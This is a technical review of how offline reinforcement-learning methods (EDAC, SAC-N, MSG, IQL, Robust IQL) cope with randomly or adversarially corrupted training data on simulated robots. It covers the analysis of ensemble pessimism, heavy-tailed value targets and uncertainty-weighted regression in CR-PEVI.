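On Hopper with corrupted next states, the means and standard deviations are identical under random and adversarial corruption, at 5.9 ± 1.2 for EDAC and 3.9 ± 2.2 for SAC-N. The policies may have failed in exactly the same way both times, or one pair of entries may repeat the other by mistake, but the returns are close to zero in either case.

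MSG beat EDAC in ten of the twelve settings that Ye and colleagues tested, but trailed EDAC on average in the Robust IQL study. Ye and colleagues did not corrupt actions, the one element whose corruption EDAC handles very well, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it. When the Robust IQL comparison is limited to rewards and next states, MSG leads under random corruption, 13.7 to 8.0, but EDAC still leads under adversarial corruption, 20.4 to 13.2.

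That second lead depends on one setting, Walker2d with adversarial rewards, where EDAC scored 57.3 and MSG 9.6. EDAC's score there had a spread of ±33.2 over only four seeds. Without this setting, MSG is slightly ahead, by 13.9 to 13.0. The lead also depends on how severe the corruption is. At scale 2, again counting only rewards and next states, MSG leads under adversarial corruption by 8.6 to 1.0 on Walker2d and Hopper.

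A difference in severity could therefore explain much of the remaining disagreement. With adversarial rewards, all three methods had returns near zero on HalfCheetah in Ye and colleagues' experiments, whereas EDAC and MSG scored 40.3 and 47.7 there in the Robust IQL study. The two studies also used different HalfCheetah datasets, which may have contributed. The small ensembles probably mattered little on Walker2d and Hopper, because An and colleagues found that five critics were enough for SAC-N on clean medium-replay data.

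MSG keeps more of its performance than EDAC when rewards or next states are badly wrong, but neither ranking means that MSG is robust. In the Robust IQL study, its average for those two elements was still well below behaviour cloning's.

### Attacks built from EDAC's own critics

The adversarial data in the Robust IQL study may put EDAC at a disadvantage, because the attack on states, actions and next states uses the critics of an EDAC agent trained on clean data. A new EDAC agent is likely to learn similar critics, so the attack could be more effective against EDAC than against MSG or IQL.

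The scores show little sign of such an effect. When corruption of the actions changed from random to adversarial, EDAC kept 43% of its average score, behaviour cloning 45%, IQL 49% and MSG 57%. With corrupted states, EDAC's average rose from 1.0 to 12.4, though almost all of the gain came from Hopper, where its score varied widely (36.2 ± 16.2). With corrupted next states, EDAC was already near zero under random noise, so the attack could hardly lower its score further. The adversarial reward rule doesn't involve a trained agent.

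Ye and colleagues built their adversarial next states with MSG's critics for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and with EDAC's for Hopper, where EDAC performed much better than MSG on clean data. Their attack used 10 gradient steps instead of 100. On Walker2d, MSG scored 506 and EDAC scored −5, even though the attack used MSG's own critics. On HalfCheetah, MSG scored −87 and EDAC scored 374, but the standard deviations of 1,056 and 590 are too large to tell whether the choice of critic made a difference.

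### How far the results generalise

Rui Yang and Tong Zhang co-wrote both studies of single-element corruption, so the studies are not independent. Yang, Wang and colleagues also report results for single-element corruption, but their numbers for behaviour cloning, EDAC and MSG repeat those in the Robust IQL study. Only their results for simultaneous corruption add new evidence about these three methods.

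Most of the evidence also comes from three simulated robots. The main exception is a test by Yang, Zhong and colleagues, who randomly corrupted 20% of the transitions in four antmaze datasets. EDAC and behaviour cloning scored 0.0 in all sixteen settings, while IQL averaged 19.4. EDAC's zeros are hard to attribute to corruption, because Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles with shared pessimistic targets failed in the mazes even on clean data.

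How these studies store the data may matter more in practice. In an unbroken recording, the next state of one transition is also the state of the following transition. Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupt the two copies separately, arguing that errors can arise after a program has split the recording into transitions and loaded them into memory. If the recording stores each state only once, a faulty sensor reading corrupts both a next state and a state. Ordinary sensor faults would then combine the two kinds of corruption under which EDAC scored lowest.

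## Why does pessimism based on disagreement fail on corrupted data?

False next states make SAC-N and EDAC fail on nearly every task, while random errors in the actions barely lower EDAC's scores on Hopper and Walker2d. The failure has four plausible causes: the critics all learn from the same false records, the penalty is meant for actions outside the data, false next states create extreme value targets that a repeated minimum keeps pushing down, and policy optimization exploits whatever errors remain. The most direct experiments used IQL, so much of the explanation for SAC-N and EDAC is inference.

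### Critics can agree on a wrong value

Disagreement between critics exposes an error only if the critics make different errors. But all the critics in an ensemble train on the same records, so a false record biases their estimates in the same direction.

Suppose a robot can apply torque A, whose true value is 100, or torque B, whose true value is 110. The dataset has 1,000 records of each. In 30% of A's records, a false reward or next state raises the value target by 60. The squared loss moves every critic towards the average target, which for A is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 160 = 118. Ten critics might then estimate A's value at 116 to 120 and B's at 108 to 112. The standard deviation is about 1.3 for both torques, so any penalty based on it lowers both values by the same amount, and the policy picks A, the worse torque.

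Collecting more data wouldn't help if 30% of A's new records were also false. The critics' estimates would move closer together, but around the same wrong value.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that offline learning, unlike online learning, is generally impossible if the learner doesn't know what share of the data is corrupt. Training more critics on the same data doesn't reveal that share.

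In practice, the critics don't agree completely about corrupted records. Yang, Zhong and colleagues measured how far a low quantile of an ensemble's estimates fell below the mean, and found a larger gap for the corrupted part of a dataset than for the clean part. But they didn't compare this gap with the error in the values. In the example above, the penalty on A would have to exceed the penalty on B by more than 8 to reverse the policy's choice.

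### A penalty aimed outside the data

SAC-N and EDAC take the minimum over critics only for actions the policy chooses. They never check whether the critics disagree about the recorded action, and they give every transition the same weight in the critics' loss, however suspect it is.

A false transition can have more influence than a true one because the gradient of a squared loss is proportional to the distance between the target and the current estimate. A target 60 away from the estimate produces a gradient thirty times as large as a target 2 away.

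Ye and colleagues distinguish the usual penalty on unfamiliar actions chosen by the policy from their approach to corruption, which uses a measure of uncertainty at the recorded states and actions. Yang, Zhong and colleagues draw the same distinction between earlier ensemble methods and Robust IQL. Both papers use this distinction to justify their designs, but neither tests it separately as a cause of EDAC's failure.

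The penalty also only lowers value estimates. This may help when corruption makes a bad action look good, but it moves the estimate further from the truth when a flipped reward makes a good action look bad. The adversarial attacks on rewards and next states mostly create errors of the second kind, since they turn positive rewards negative and pick next states with low estimated values.

False next states cause a further problem. Suppose a good stride takes the robot from one ordinary state to another, but the record contains a next state that the robot never reached. The critics have little or no training data near that state, so they are likely to disagree about it, and their minimum will be low. This reduces the value target for the stride, so the penalty, though working as designed, lowers the value of a familiar, useful action.

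### Heavy-tailed value targets

To find out why dynamics corruption is so damaging, Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained IQL for 3 million steps and then examined 2,048 of its value targets. On Hopper, corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution of targets, but corrupted next states made it heavy-tailed, with extreme targets far more common than in a normal distribution.

They measured this with kurtosis. For targets $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with mean $\bar{X}$, it is

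$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (X_i - \bar{X})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (X_i - \bar{X})^2\right)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers because it uses the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean. For example, if 99% of the targets come from a normal distribution and 1% come from another with the same mean but ten times the standard deviation, the kurtosis is about 77.

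On both Hopper and Walker2d, kurtosis was significantly higher with corrupted dynamics than with clean data or corrupted rewards. Returns were generally much lower when kurtosis was higher.

That correlation alone is weak evidence, because dynamics corruption changes more than the tails of the distribution. Yang, Zhong and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a direct intervention. They replaced IQL's squared loss with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, and IQL became much more robust to dynamics corruption.

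False rewards probably affect the tails less because their size is limited. At scale 1, a random reward can't move the target by much more than 30, but the network's value estimate for a false next state has no such limit.

### One critic against two

IQL's standard implementation trains a small ensemble of two critics. It uses the lower of their estimates both to learn state values and to weight the recorded actions when it trains the policy. Yang, Zhong and colleagues compared this version with a single-critic version on Hopper and Walker2d.

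The single-critic version did notably worse under most kinds of corruption, but not under dynamics corruption. The proposed explanation is that the second critic helps because corrupted data is more uncertain. Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates gives a suspect record a lower value, which reduces its weight in the policy's training.

Under dynamics corruption on Hopper, when training used the minimum of two critics, the average value estimate kept falling and became hugely negative. A single critic, which learned an average instead of a minimum, led to a policy with higher returns. Yang, Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse to heavy-tailed targets combined with a minimum that lowers the estimates again at every update.

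IQL's critics never evaluate actions outside the dataset, so the collapse needed neither out-of-distribution actions nor a large ensemble. Two critics were enough.

SAC-N and EDAC take the same kind of minimum, usually over many more critics. They also apply it to actions that the policy chooses in corrupted next states, where the critics are likely to disagree more. It is reasonable to expect the same collapse, perhaps a faster one. This is an inference, because Yang, Zhong and colleagues ran the test only on IQL. The details could differ because the policy's choices feed back into the value targets in SAC-N and EDAC, unlike in IQL.

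Earlier work found that the minimum underestimates values even without corruption. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the minimum is meant to produce overly pessimistic targets, so that overestimates can't build up. *Action Candidate Based Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2021) points out that the minimum avoids a positive bias but creates a large negative one.

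### How a repeated minimum compounds

A toy calculation shows how small reductions add up. It assumes $N$ critics share a minimum target, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the critics' estimates have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every state and action. The expected minimum is then $k\sigma$ below the mean, where $k$ is about 1.56 for ten critics.

If the estimates are currently $e$ below the true values, one more backup puts them $\gamma(e + k\sigma)$ below. They stop falling when the two quantities are equal:

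$$e = \frac{\gamma k \sigma}{1-\gamma} = 99\,k\sigma$$

With a disagreement of 1, ten critics' estimates end up about 154 below the true values. Each backup subtracts only about 1.5, but the discount factor carries 99% of the existing shortfall into the next backup.

Suppose instead that disagreement is a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the error, so $\sigma = \rho e$. Each backup then multiplies the error by $\gamma(1 + k\rho)$, which is greater than 1 when $k\rho$ exceeds about 0.0101. Above that threshold, the estimates fall without limit.

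| Critics | $k$ | Fall in value when disagreement is always 1 | Ratio of disagreement to error above which estimates diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.56 | 154 | 0.65% |
| 500 | 3.03 | 300 | 0.33% |

With ten critics and a discount factor of 0.99, a ratio of 1% doubles the error about every 128 backups, so even a very weak feedback loop is enough for divergence. This assumes that disagreement grows in proportion to the error, which no experiment has shown.

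Low value estimates don't necessarily ruin a policy, because if every estimate falls by 154, the ranking of the actions stays the same. The policy gets worse when some estimates fall more than others, which could easily happen with corrupted data, since only some of the records contain a false next state.

On Hopper and Walker2d, even a uniform drop in the value estimates could do harm. An episode ends when the robot falls over, and the value target for that last step has no future term. If the estimates for staying upright become negative enough, falling over will have the higher estimated value. This could explain why SAC-N and EDAC earned almost nothing on Hopper with false next states in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The hypothesis is untested, and it can't be the whole explanation because EDAC also fails on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early.

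MSG provides a partial check on the theory because its targets contain no minimum, so the downward drift in the toy calculation shouldn't occur. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with random dynamics corruption on Walker2d and Hopper, MSG achieved substantial returns, while SAC-N and EDAC fell to about zero. That corruption was fairly mild, affecting 10% of next states at a scale of 0.5. In the Robust IQL study, which corrupted 30% at a scale of 1, MSG also did poorly on these robots.

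Separate targets may therefore protect against mild dynamics corruption, but they aren't enough when it is severe. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the targets, because MSG also penalizes the policy differently. A cleaner test would change only the targets and record the value estimates throughout training.

### A policy that searches for errors

SAC-N, EDAC and MSG train the policy to choose actions with high estimated values, so it tends to choose actions whose values are still overestimated after the penalty for disagreement. IQL instead trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values.

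For example, suppose the recorded torques in some state lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and the critics have a false peak at 0.9. A policy that follows the critics' gradient can climb to 0.9, but one that imitates recorded actions has no examples near 0.9 to copy. False values can still make the imitating policy favor the wrong recorded torque, but they don't push it outside the recorded range.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested which part of IQL makes it robust. They corrupted all four elements of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, each at a rate of 0.1 and a scale of 1, and compared four versions:

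- standard IQL, with the expectile parameter τ at 0.7, so that state values lean towards the better recorded actions
- IQL with τ at 0.5, which turns the expectile into an ordinary average
- IQL without the expectile step, whose critic learns from the policy's own action in the next state but whose policy still imitates recorded actions
- IQL with its usual value learning, but with a policy that directly maximizes the critic's estimate

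Standard IQL did better than the two other versions that imitate recorded actions, so the expectile step helps. But the version that maximizes the critic's estimate scored nearly zero, far below behaviour cloning. Yang, Zhong and colleagues conclude that imitation is the key to IQL's robustness.

The comparison isolates the policy step well, because IQL trains its critics without using the policy. Standard IQL and the maximizing version should therefore have had similar value estimates and differed mainly in how they used those estimates to choose a policy.

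However, the result doesn't show that corruption caused the failure. The maximizing version has no large ensemble to penalize unfamiliar actions, so it might have failed on clean data too. Soft actor-critic with two critics, which also maximizes estimated value, fails on both robots even with clean medium-replay data. EDAC's ensemble is meant to prevent this kind of failure. Measuring the effect of policy search under corruption would require keeping EDAC's critics, replacing its policy step with imitation, and comparing this version with the original EDAC on clean and corrupted data.

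Searching for high values probably magnifies errors that the critics have already made. It can't cause the failure on its own, since EDAC also searches for high values and still withstands random errors in the actions on Hopper and Walker2d.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for imitation. They prove that, apart from ordinary imitation errors, corruption lowers the value of IQL's policy by at most

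$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{n}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of transitions, and $M$, which is at least 1, is larger when the data covers the relevant behaviour poorly. The bound goes to zero as the average corruption per transition, $\zeta/n$, goes to zero.

The theorem has little bearing on the benchmark results, though. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, while values in the paper's setting range only from 0 to $100\,R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\zeta/n$ is below 0.000025. The proof also assumes that IQL has learned the optimal value function, so it doesn't cover the collapse in value estimates under dynamics corruption.

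### Improvement followed by collapse

In some experiments, Ye and colleagues saw EDAC and SAC-N improve at first and then lose most of their performance as training went on. They suggest the cause is bootstrapping, in which critics learn from targets built on their own estimates. Errors pass from one estimate to the next, so corruption may take a long time to do its full damage. Yang, Zhong and colleagues also saw baseline methods deteriorate during training and offer a similar explanation, but neither group tested it.

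The toy calculation produces a delay of this kind. In Ye and colleagues' code, MSG's targets come from slowly updated critics that move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each step, so one full backup takes roughly 200 steps. If SAC-N and EDAC update at the same rate, an error that doubles every 128 backups doubles about every 26,000 steps. An error of 0.1, which is too small to matter, would grow to about 100 after about 260,000 steps, well within a training run of 3 million.

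Other processes could produce the same learning curve. Neural networks often learn broad patterns before they fit individual noisy examples, so the critics might learn mostly from the true records first and memorize the false ones later. The penalty on unfamiliar actions also keeps growing during training, as Nikulin and colleagues found on clean data.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proposes another cause. It suggests that corruption creates sharp minima in the training loss, where a small change in the network's weights would raise the loss a lot. IQL and Robust IQL consistently performed better with an optimizer that favors flatter minima. This result fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that sharp minima cause EDAC and SAC-N to collapse, because the methods that improved train their policies by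 imitation.

Decision Transformer, which does not use bootstrapping, provides some indirect evidence. It treats a recording as a sequence and learns to predict actions from past states, past actions and future rewards. In Yang, Zhong and colleagues' random-corruption tests, it averaged 51.1 over the three robots with false states or next states, which are the same thing in its data format, while EDAC averaged about 1. With false rewards, Decision Transformer averaged 60.9 and EDAC averaged 15.2.

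These results fit the idea that bootstrapping spreads the damage. But Decision Transformer also uses several past states at once, which can help it cope with a single corrupted one, so bootstrapping isn't the only difference.

When the actions were false, the order reversed. Decision Transformer averaged only 20.7, compared with EDAC's 77.1.

### Why random errors in actions do less damage

A random error in an action leaves the reward and next state correct, so it doesn't introduce an extreme value target. The critics merely learn to associate the outcome with the wrong action. If the errors are equally likely in every direction, they may blur the value function without moving its peak.

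Suppose the true value of a torque $a$ is $100 - 50(a - 0.5)^2$, so the best torque is 0.5. The dataset contains many evenly spread torques, and 30% of them have a random error of up to 0.4 in either direction. On average, the errors lower the learned value by 0.3 × 50 × 0.4²/3 = 0.8 at every torque well inside the recorded range. The highest learned value drops to 99.2, but it is still at a torque of 0.5, so the policy still chooses the best torque.

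No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits several results. Adversarial errors aren't random in direction. They attach the outcomes of good actions to actions with low estimated values, which can move the peak, and they roughly halve EDAC's score. Decision Transformer, by contrast, copies actions instead of searching for valuable ones, so false actions directly corrupt what it has to imitate. (Random errors hardly hurt behaviour cloning, however, so copying alone can't explain Decision Transformer's low scores.)

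The example also assumes that actions are evenly spread. Medium-replay data comes from many stages of an agent's learning and covers a wide range of actions, so a false record often has genuine ones nearby to counteract it. Medium-expert data comes from two policies and probably covers a narrower range. A false action is more likely to land where there are no genuine records to counteract it, and the critics may learn that an untried action leads to an expert's results.

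With 30% of the actions randomly corrupted in medium-expert data, Yang, Zhong and colleagues report that EDAC scores 45.4 on HalfCheetah, 48.4 on Walker2d and 23.5 on Hopper. On the clean versions of these datasets, EDAC scored 106.3, 114.7 and 110.7 in An and colleagues' experiments. EDAC's resistance to corrupted actions therefore seems to depend on the dataset.

Two results fit the blurring hypothesis less well. Doubling the size of the errors in medium-replay data hurt EDAC badly on Hopper but only slightly on Walker2d, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why the robots differ so much. MSG also learns from correct rewards and next states when only the actions are false, yet it averaged only about half of EDAC's score. Some of that gap may already exist on clean data, but EDAC's shared targets or its more varied gradients might also help.

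## Why should down-weighting uncertain transitions limit the damage?

SAC-N, EDAC and MSG give every transition the same weight in the critics' loss, so a false record can do a lot of harm where other records are scarce. Uncertainty weighting divides each transition's loss by a measure of the uncertainty at its state and action. This limits how far any one record can shift the critics' estimates, even though the method doesn't identify which records are false.

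In a least-squares fit, the same error does more damage at some points than at others. Suppose a value equals $wx$, where $x$ is a single feature and $w$ is an unknown slope, and the dataset has 100 points at $x = 0.1$ and one at $x = 1$. An error of $c$ in the outcome at $x_i$ shifts the fitted slope by $x_i c / \sum_j x_j^2$. Here $\sum_j x_j^2 = 100 \times 0.01 + 1 = 2$, so an error of 5 shifts the slope by 2.5 at $x = 1$ but by only 0.25 at $x = 0.1$, and an adversary who could falsify one outcome would choose the point at $x = 1$.

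### From bandits to offline data

The weights come from work on linear contextual bandits. An agent repeatedly chooses among options, each with a feature vector $x$, and earns a reward that averages $\theta^\top x$, where the vector $\theta$ is unknown. Its choices don't affect later rounds. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary who alters each reward after seeing it and the agent's choice. The corruption level $C$ is the total size of these changes. Regret is the reward the agent loses over $K$ rounds by not always choosing the best option.

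A standard algorithm, OFUL, estimates $\theta$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the option with the highest total. He and colleagues show that its estimation error is at most of the order of

$$\Big\|\sum_i x_i \eta_i\Big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} + \Big\|\sum_i x_i c_i\Big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the noise and $c_i$ the corruption in round $i$. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much data the agent has in each direction, and $\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$ is large where it has little. With $d$ features, the noise term is about $\sqrt{d}$, but the standard bound on the corruption term is of order $C$. The exploration bonus has to cover both in every round, which adds a term proportional to $C\sqrt{K}$ to the regret bound.

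CW-OFUL gives each round the weight $w_i = \min(1, \alpha/\|x_i\|_{\Sigma^{-1}})$. A reward corrupted by $c_i$ then adds at most $|c_i|\, w_i \|x_i\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \alpha |c_i|$ to the corruption term, so the whole term is at most $\alpha C$.

A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the effect of corruption, but it also slows learning about unfamiliar options, which adds a term of order $d^{1.5}/\alpha$ to the regret. Setting $\alpha$ near $\sqrt{d}/C$ balances these two effects and gives a regret of order $d\sqrt{K} + dC$, up to logarithmic factors. This regret matches known lower bounds.

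When $C$ is unknown, the agent can guess $\sqrt{K}$. The regret stays at the clean-data rate if $C$ is at most $\sqrt{K}$, but can grow in proportion to $K$ if $C$ is larger. He and colleagues prove that any algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data has essentially the same weakness.

The weights have been described as a guard against options whose rewards are "more likely corrupted by a large amount". The proof doesn't rely on this assumption, because it bounds the damage no matter which rewards the adversary corrupts.

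Ye, Xiong, Gu and Zhang then extended the weighting to online reinforcement learning with nonlinear value functions. According to Ye and colleagues, that method's regret depends linearly on the corruption level ζ. An online agent can compute each weight from earlier rounds, but in an offline dataset each transition's uncertainty depends on the weights of all the others. Ye and colleagues therefore had to solve for all the weights together.

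### Noise and corruption in the regression error

Ye and colleagues begin with a problem that has only one step. Each record pairs a state and action, $z_i$, with an outcome $y_i = \bar f(z_i) + \epsilon_i + \zeta_i$, the sum of the true value, random noise and corruption. The total corruption is $\zeta = \sum_i |\zeta_i|$. Least squares chooses a function $\hat f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions with values between 0 and 1. Its squared error on the data splits into three parts:

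$$\sum_i (\hat f - \bar f)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i \big[(\hat f - y_i)^2 - (\bar f - y_i)^2\big]}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{2\sum_i (\hat f - \bar f)\,\epsilon_i}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{2\sum_i (\hat f - \bar f)\,\zeta_i}_{\text{corruption}}$$

Here $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ stand for their values at $z_i$. The first part can't be positive, because $\hat f$ fits the recorded outcomes at least as well as $\bar f$ does.

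The noise partly cancels, which leaves a term of order $\ln N$, where the covering number $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to a given precision. Corruption may not cancel, because an adversary can push many outcomes in whichever direction does the most harm. Since $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ differ by at most 1, the corruption term can be as large as $2\zeta$.

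The square root of the total error gives the confidence radius, which is how far the true function might lie from the fitted one. For ordinary least squares, it is of order

$$\sqrt{\zeta + \ln N}$$

Weighted regression divides each squared error by $\sigma_i^2$. Let $L = \sum_i (\hat f - \bar f)^2/\sigma_i^2$ be the weighted error. Ye and colleagues choose the weights so that, for every record,

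$$\frac{|\hat f(z_i) - \bar f(z_i)|}{\sigma_i^2} \le 2\alpha\sqrt{\lambda + L}$$

where $\lambda$ is a regularization constant. The corruption term is then of order $\alpha\zeta\sqrt{L}$ instead of $\zeta$. This makes $L$ at most about $\ln N + \alpha\zeta\sqrt{L}$, and solving for $\sqrt{L}$ gives a radius of order

$$\alpha\zeta + \sqrt{\ln N}$$

For example, if $\ln N$ is 25 and $\zeta$ is 400, the ordinary radius is about 20.6, ignoring constants. With $\alpha = 0.0125$, the weighted radius is 5 + 5 = 10. It stays at 10 as $\zeta$ grows if $\alpha$ shrinks in inverse proportion. The weighted radius gives less weight to errors on uncertain records, so the two radii aren't directly comparable. Reducing $\alpha$ shrinks the radius but increases the measured uncertainty, since more records lose weight.

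### The weight formula

The weights that Ye and colleagues want satisfy

$$\sigma_i^2 = \max\left(1,\; \frac{u_i}{\alpha}\right), \qquad u_i = \sup_{g} \frac{|g(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_j g(z_j)^2/\sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $g$ is the difference between any two functions in $\mathcal{F}$, and the uncertainty $u_i$ at record $z_i$ is the largest value the ratio can approach. The numerator is the size of $g$ at $z_i$, and the denominator measures $g$ over the whole dataset. The ratio is large when two functions nearly agree on the dataset as a whole but disagree at $z_i$.

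When the functions are linear in a feature vector $\phi$, the uncertainty is essentially $\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}$, where $\Lambda = \sum_j \phi_j\phi_j^\top/\sigma_j^2$. Ye and colleagues interpret $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ as the effective number of records in the direction of $\phi$. A transition with $m$ effective records has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it keeps its full weight if $m$ is at least $1/\alpha^2$, which is 100 when $\alpha = 0.1$.

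Because $\sigma_i^2$ appears on both sides of the formula, the algorithm finds it by iteration:

1. Set every $\sigma_i^2$ to 1.
2. Compute every transition's uncertainty with the current weights, and update all the $\sigma_i^2$.
3. Repeat until no $\sigma_i^2$ more than doubles in one pass.

Raising any $\sigma_j^2$ makes the denominators smaller, so the values can only rise from one pass to the next. They can't exceed the larger of 1 and $1/(\alpha\sqrt{\lambda})$, so they converge. Ye and colleagues prove that the stopping rule leaves each $\sigma_i^2$ within a factor of two of the formula's value. That is accurate enough for the confidence radius and explains the 2 in $2\alpha\sqrt{\lambda + L}$.

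For the straight-line example, take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$. In the first pass, the point at $x = 1$ has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, which gives it a $\sigma^2$ of 7.07. The points at $x = 0.1$ have an uncertainty of 0.071, which is below $\alpha$, so they keep a $\sigma^2$ of 1. In the second pass, $\Lambda$ is 1 + 1/7.07 = 1.14, and the large point's $\sigma^2$ rises to 9.36. This is less than double the previous value, so the iteration stops. (Further passes would take it to about 9.5.)

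| | Least squares | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Change in slope from an error of 5 at $x = 1$ | 2.5 | 0.48 |
| Change in slope from an error of 5 at one point with $x = 0.1$ | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Standard error of the slope on clean data with a noise variance of 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The weights give a large point nearly the same influence as an ordinary one. A single error of 5 can then do only about a fifth as much damage, but the fit depends more on the ordinary points. If an adversary adds 5 to the outcomes of 20 ordinary points, the slope shifts by 5.0 without weights and 9.0 with them. The weights also discount the large point when it is clean, which makes the slope less precise.

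### CR-PEVI

Ye and colleagues build the weights into an algorithm called CR-PEVI, short for Corruption-Robust Pessimistic Value Iteration. It applies to episodes of $H$ steps and works backwards from the last one, after which there is no future value. At each step, it does the following:

1. Compute the weights from the states and actions recorded at that step.
2. Fit a function $\hat f$ by weighted least squares to value targets, each of which is the reward plus the pessimistic value of the recorded next state.
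3. Form a confidence set of all functions within a radius $\beta$ of $\hat f$, and use it to compute an uncertainty $b(s,a)$ for any state and action, with the same ratio as in the weight formula.
4. Set the pessimistic value to $\max(0,\; \hat f(s,a) - \beta\, b(s,a))$.
5. Choose the action with the highest pessimistic value in each state.

CR-PEVI computes the weights from uncertainty at the recorded actions and the penalty from uncertainty at the candidate actions. The weights let it use a radius of order $\alpha\zeta + \sqrt{\ln N}$ in the penalty.

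### The weights ignore recorded outcomes

Neither the reward nor the next state appears in the weight formula, so two transitions with the same state and action get the same weight, even if only one is corrupted. In a problem with a separate value for every state-action pair, the weighted average for each pair therefore equals the ordinary average.

In the earlier example of two torques, false outcomes raised A's average from 100 to 118, above B's 110. Weighting leaves it at 118.

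The penalty still accounts for the possible size of the corruption. For a pair with $m$ records, the formulas above imply a penalty of at least $\zeta/m$, ignoring constants. An adversary with a total budget of $\zeta$ could move the pair's average by at most this amount. In the torque example, 300 targets were each 60 too high, so $\zeta$ is 18,000. With 1,000 records of each torque, $\zeta/m$ is 18 for both. Subtracting 18 from each estimate leaves A ahead, by 100 to 92, and the policy still picks the worse torque. This is consistent with the theory, which limits how much value the policy can lose but doesn't guarantee that the false records will be found.

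Down-weighting also leaves a record's influence proportional to its error. In the straight-line example, an error of 5,000 at one of the ordinary points would shift the weighted slope by about 450. The Huber loss, which helped IQL under dynamics corruption, limits the effect of an extreme target no matter how common its state and action are.

Some of the most valuable records may receive low weights because they are rare. For example, a dataset of mostly mediocre behaviour may contain only a few uncorrupted records of a much better action.

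### Replacing the formula with ensemble disagreement

For neural networks, the weight formula would require a search over pairs of networks for every transition. The practical version, uncertainty-weighted MSG, uses ensemble disagreement instead. Ye and colleagues justify this with a lemma about linear Q-functions. If the noise in the value targets is independent and Gaussian with a variance of 1, and every $\sigma_i^2$ is 1, then

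$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(s,a)\big) = \phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)$$

The standard deviation of the estimates is then exactly the linear uncertainty. In the straight-line example, it would be 0.71 at $x = 1$ and 0.071 at $x = 0.1$. A second lemma shows that the linear and general formulas nearly agree when $\lambda$ is small and the function class is broad enough. Setting every $\sigma_i^2$ to 1 matches Ye and colleagues' own experiments with neural networks, which run only one pass of the iteration.

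However, the variance in the lemma comes from fresh noise in the data, whereas the critics in an MSG ensemble are all trained on the same records. Linear critics trained to convergence on identical targets that determine a unique solution would not disagree, however few records there were. Neural critics disagree because they start from different random weights and, in MSG, also because each has its own targets. The lemma therefore makes the substitution plausible but doesn't prove that it works for neural networks.

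Replacing the formula's uncertainty with the critics' disagreement also changes two properties of the weights. Disagreement scales with the noise and the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply it by roughly ten. Because critics learn from rewards and next states, their disagreement can also depend on the recorded outcomes, whereas the formula's uncertainty does not.

### Upper and lower bounds

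Ye and colleagues bound how much value CR-PEVI's policy loses compared with the optimal policy. They assume that the rewards in an episode sum to at most 1. For $n$ episodes, the loss is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{qn}} + \frac{\zeta}{qn}$$

up to logarithms. The constant $q$ measures how well the data covers everything on which the functions in the class can differ. Here $\zeta$ adds up how far corruption moves the expected value target of each transition. In a linear problem with $d$ features, $q$ is at best of order $1/d$, so the corruption term becomes $d\zeta/n$.

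The first term is the error from learning with limited data, which is present even if the data is clean. The corruption term vanishes with more data if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $n$. But if a fixed share of the transitions is corrupted, $\zeta$ usually grows in proportion to $n$, and the term stays the same size no matter how much data there is.

Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, $d\zeta/n$, which holds even for algorithms that know $\zeta$. They adapt the proof from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper by Xuezhou Zhang, Yiding Chen, Jerry Zhu and Wen Sun.

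The argument depends on the least-sampled state-action pair, which has at most 5% of the records if there are 20 pairs. An adversary who can alter 1% of the dataset can concentrate its changes on that pair and falsify at least a fifth of its records. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this can move the pair's average reward by 0.2.

Suppose the recorded average is 0.6 for one state-action pair and 0.5 for an alternative. The first pair's true average could be 0.6 or 0.4, and the data can't show which, so the learner could lose 0.1 whichever option it chooses. With twice as many pairs, it could lose twice as much. But in ordinary supervised learning, some robust methods have errors that don't grow with the number of features.

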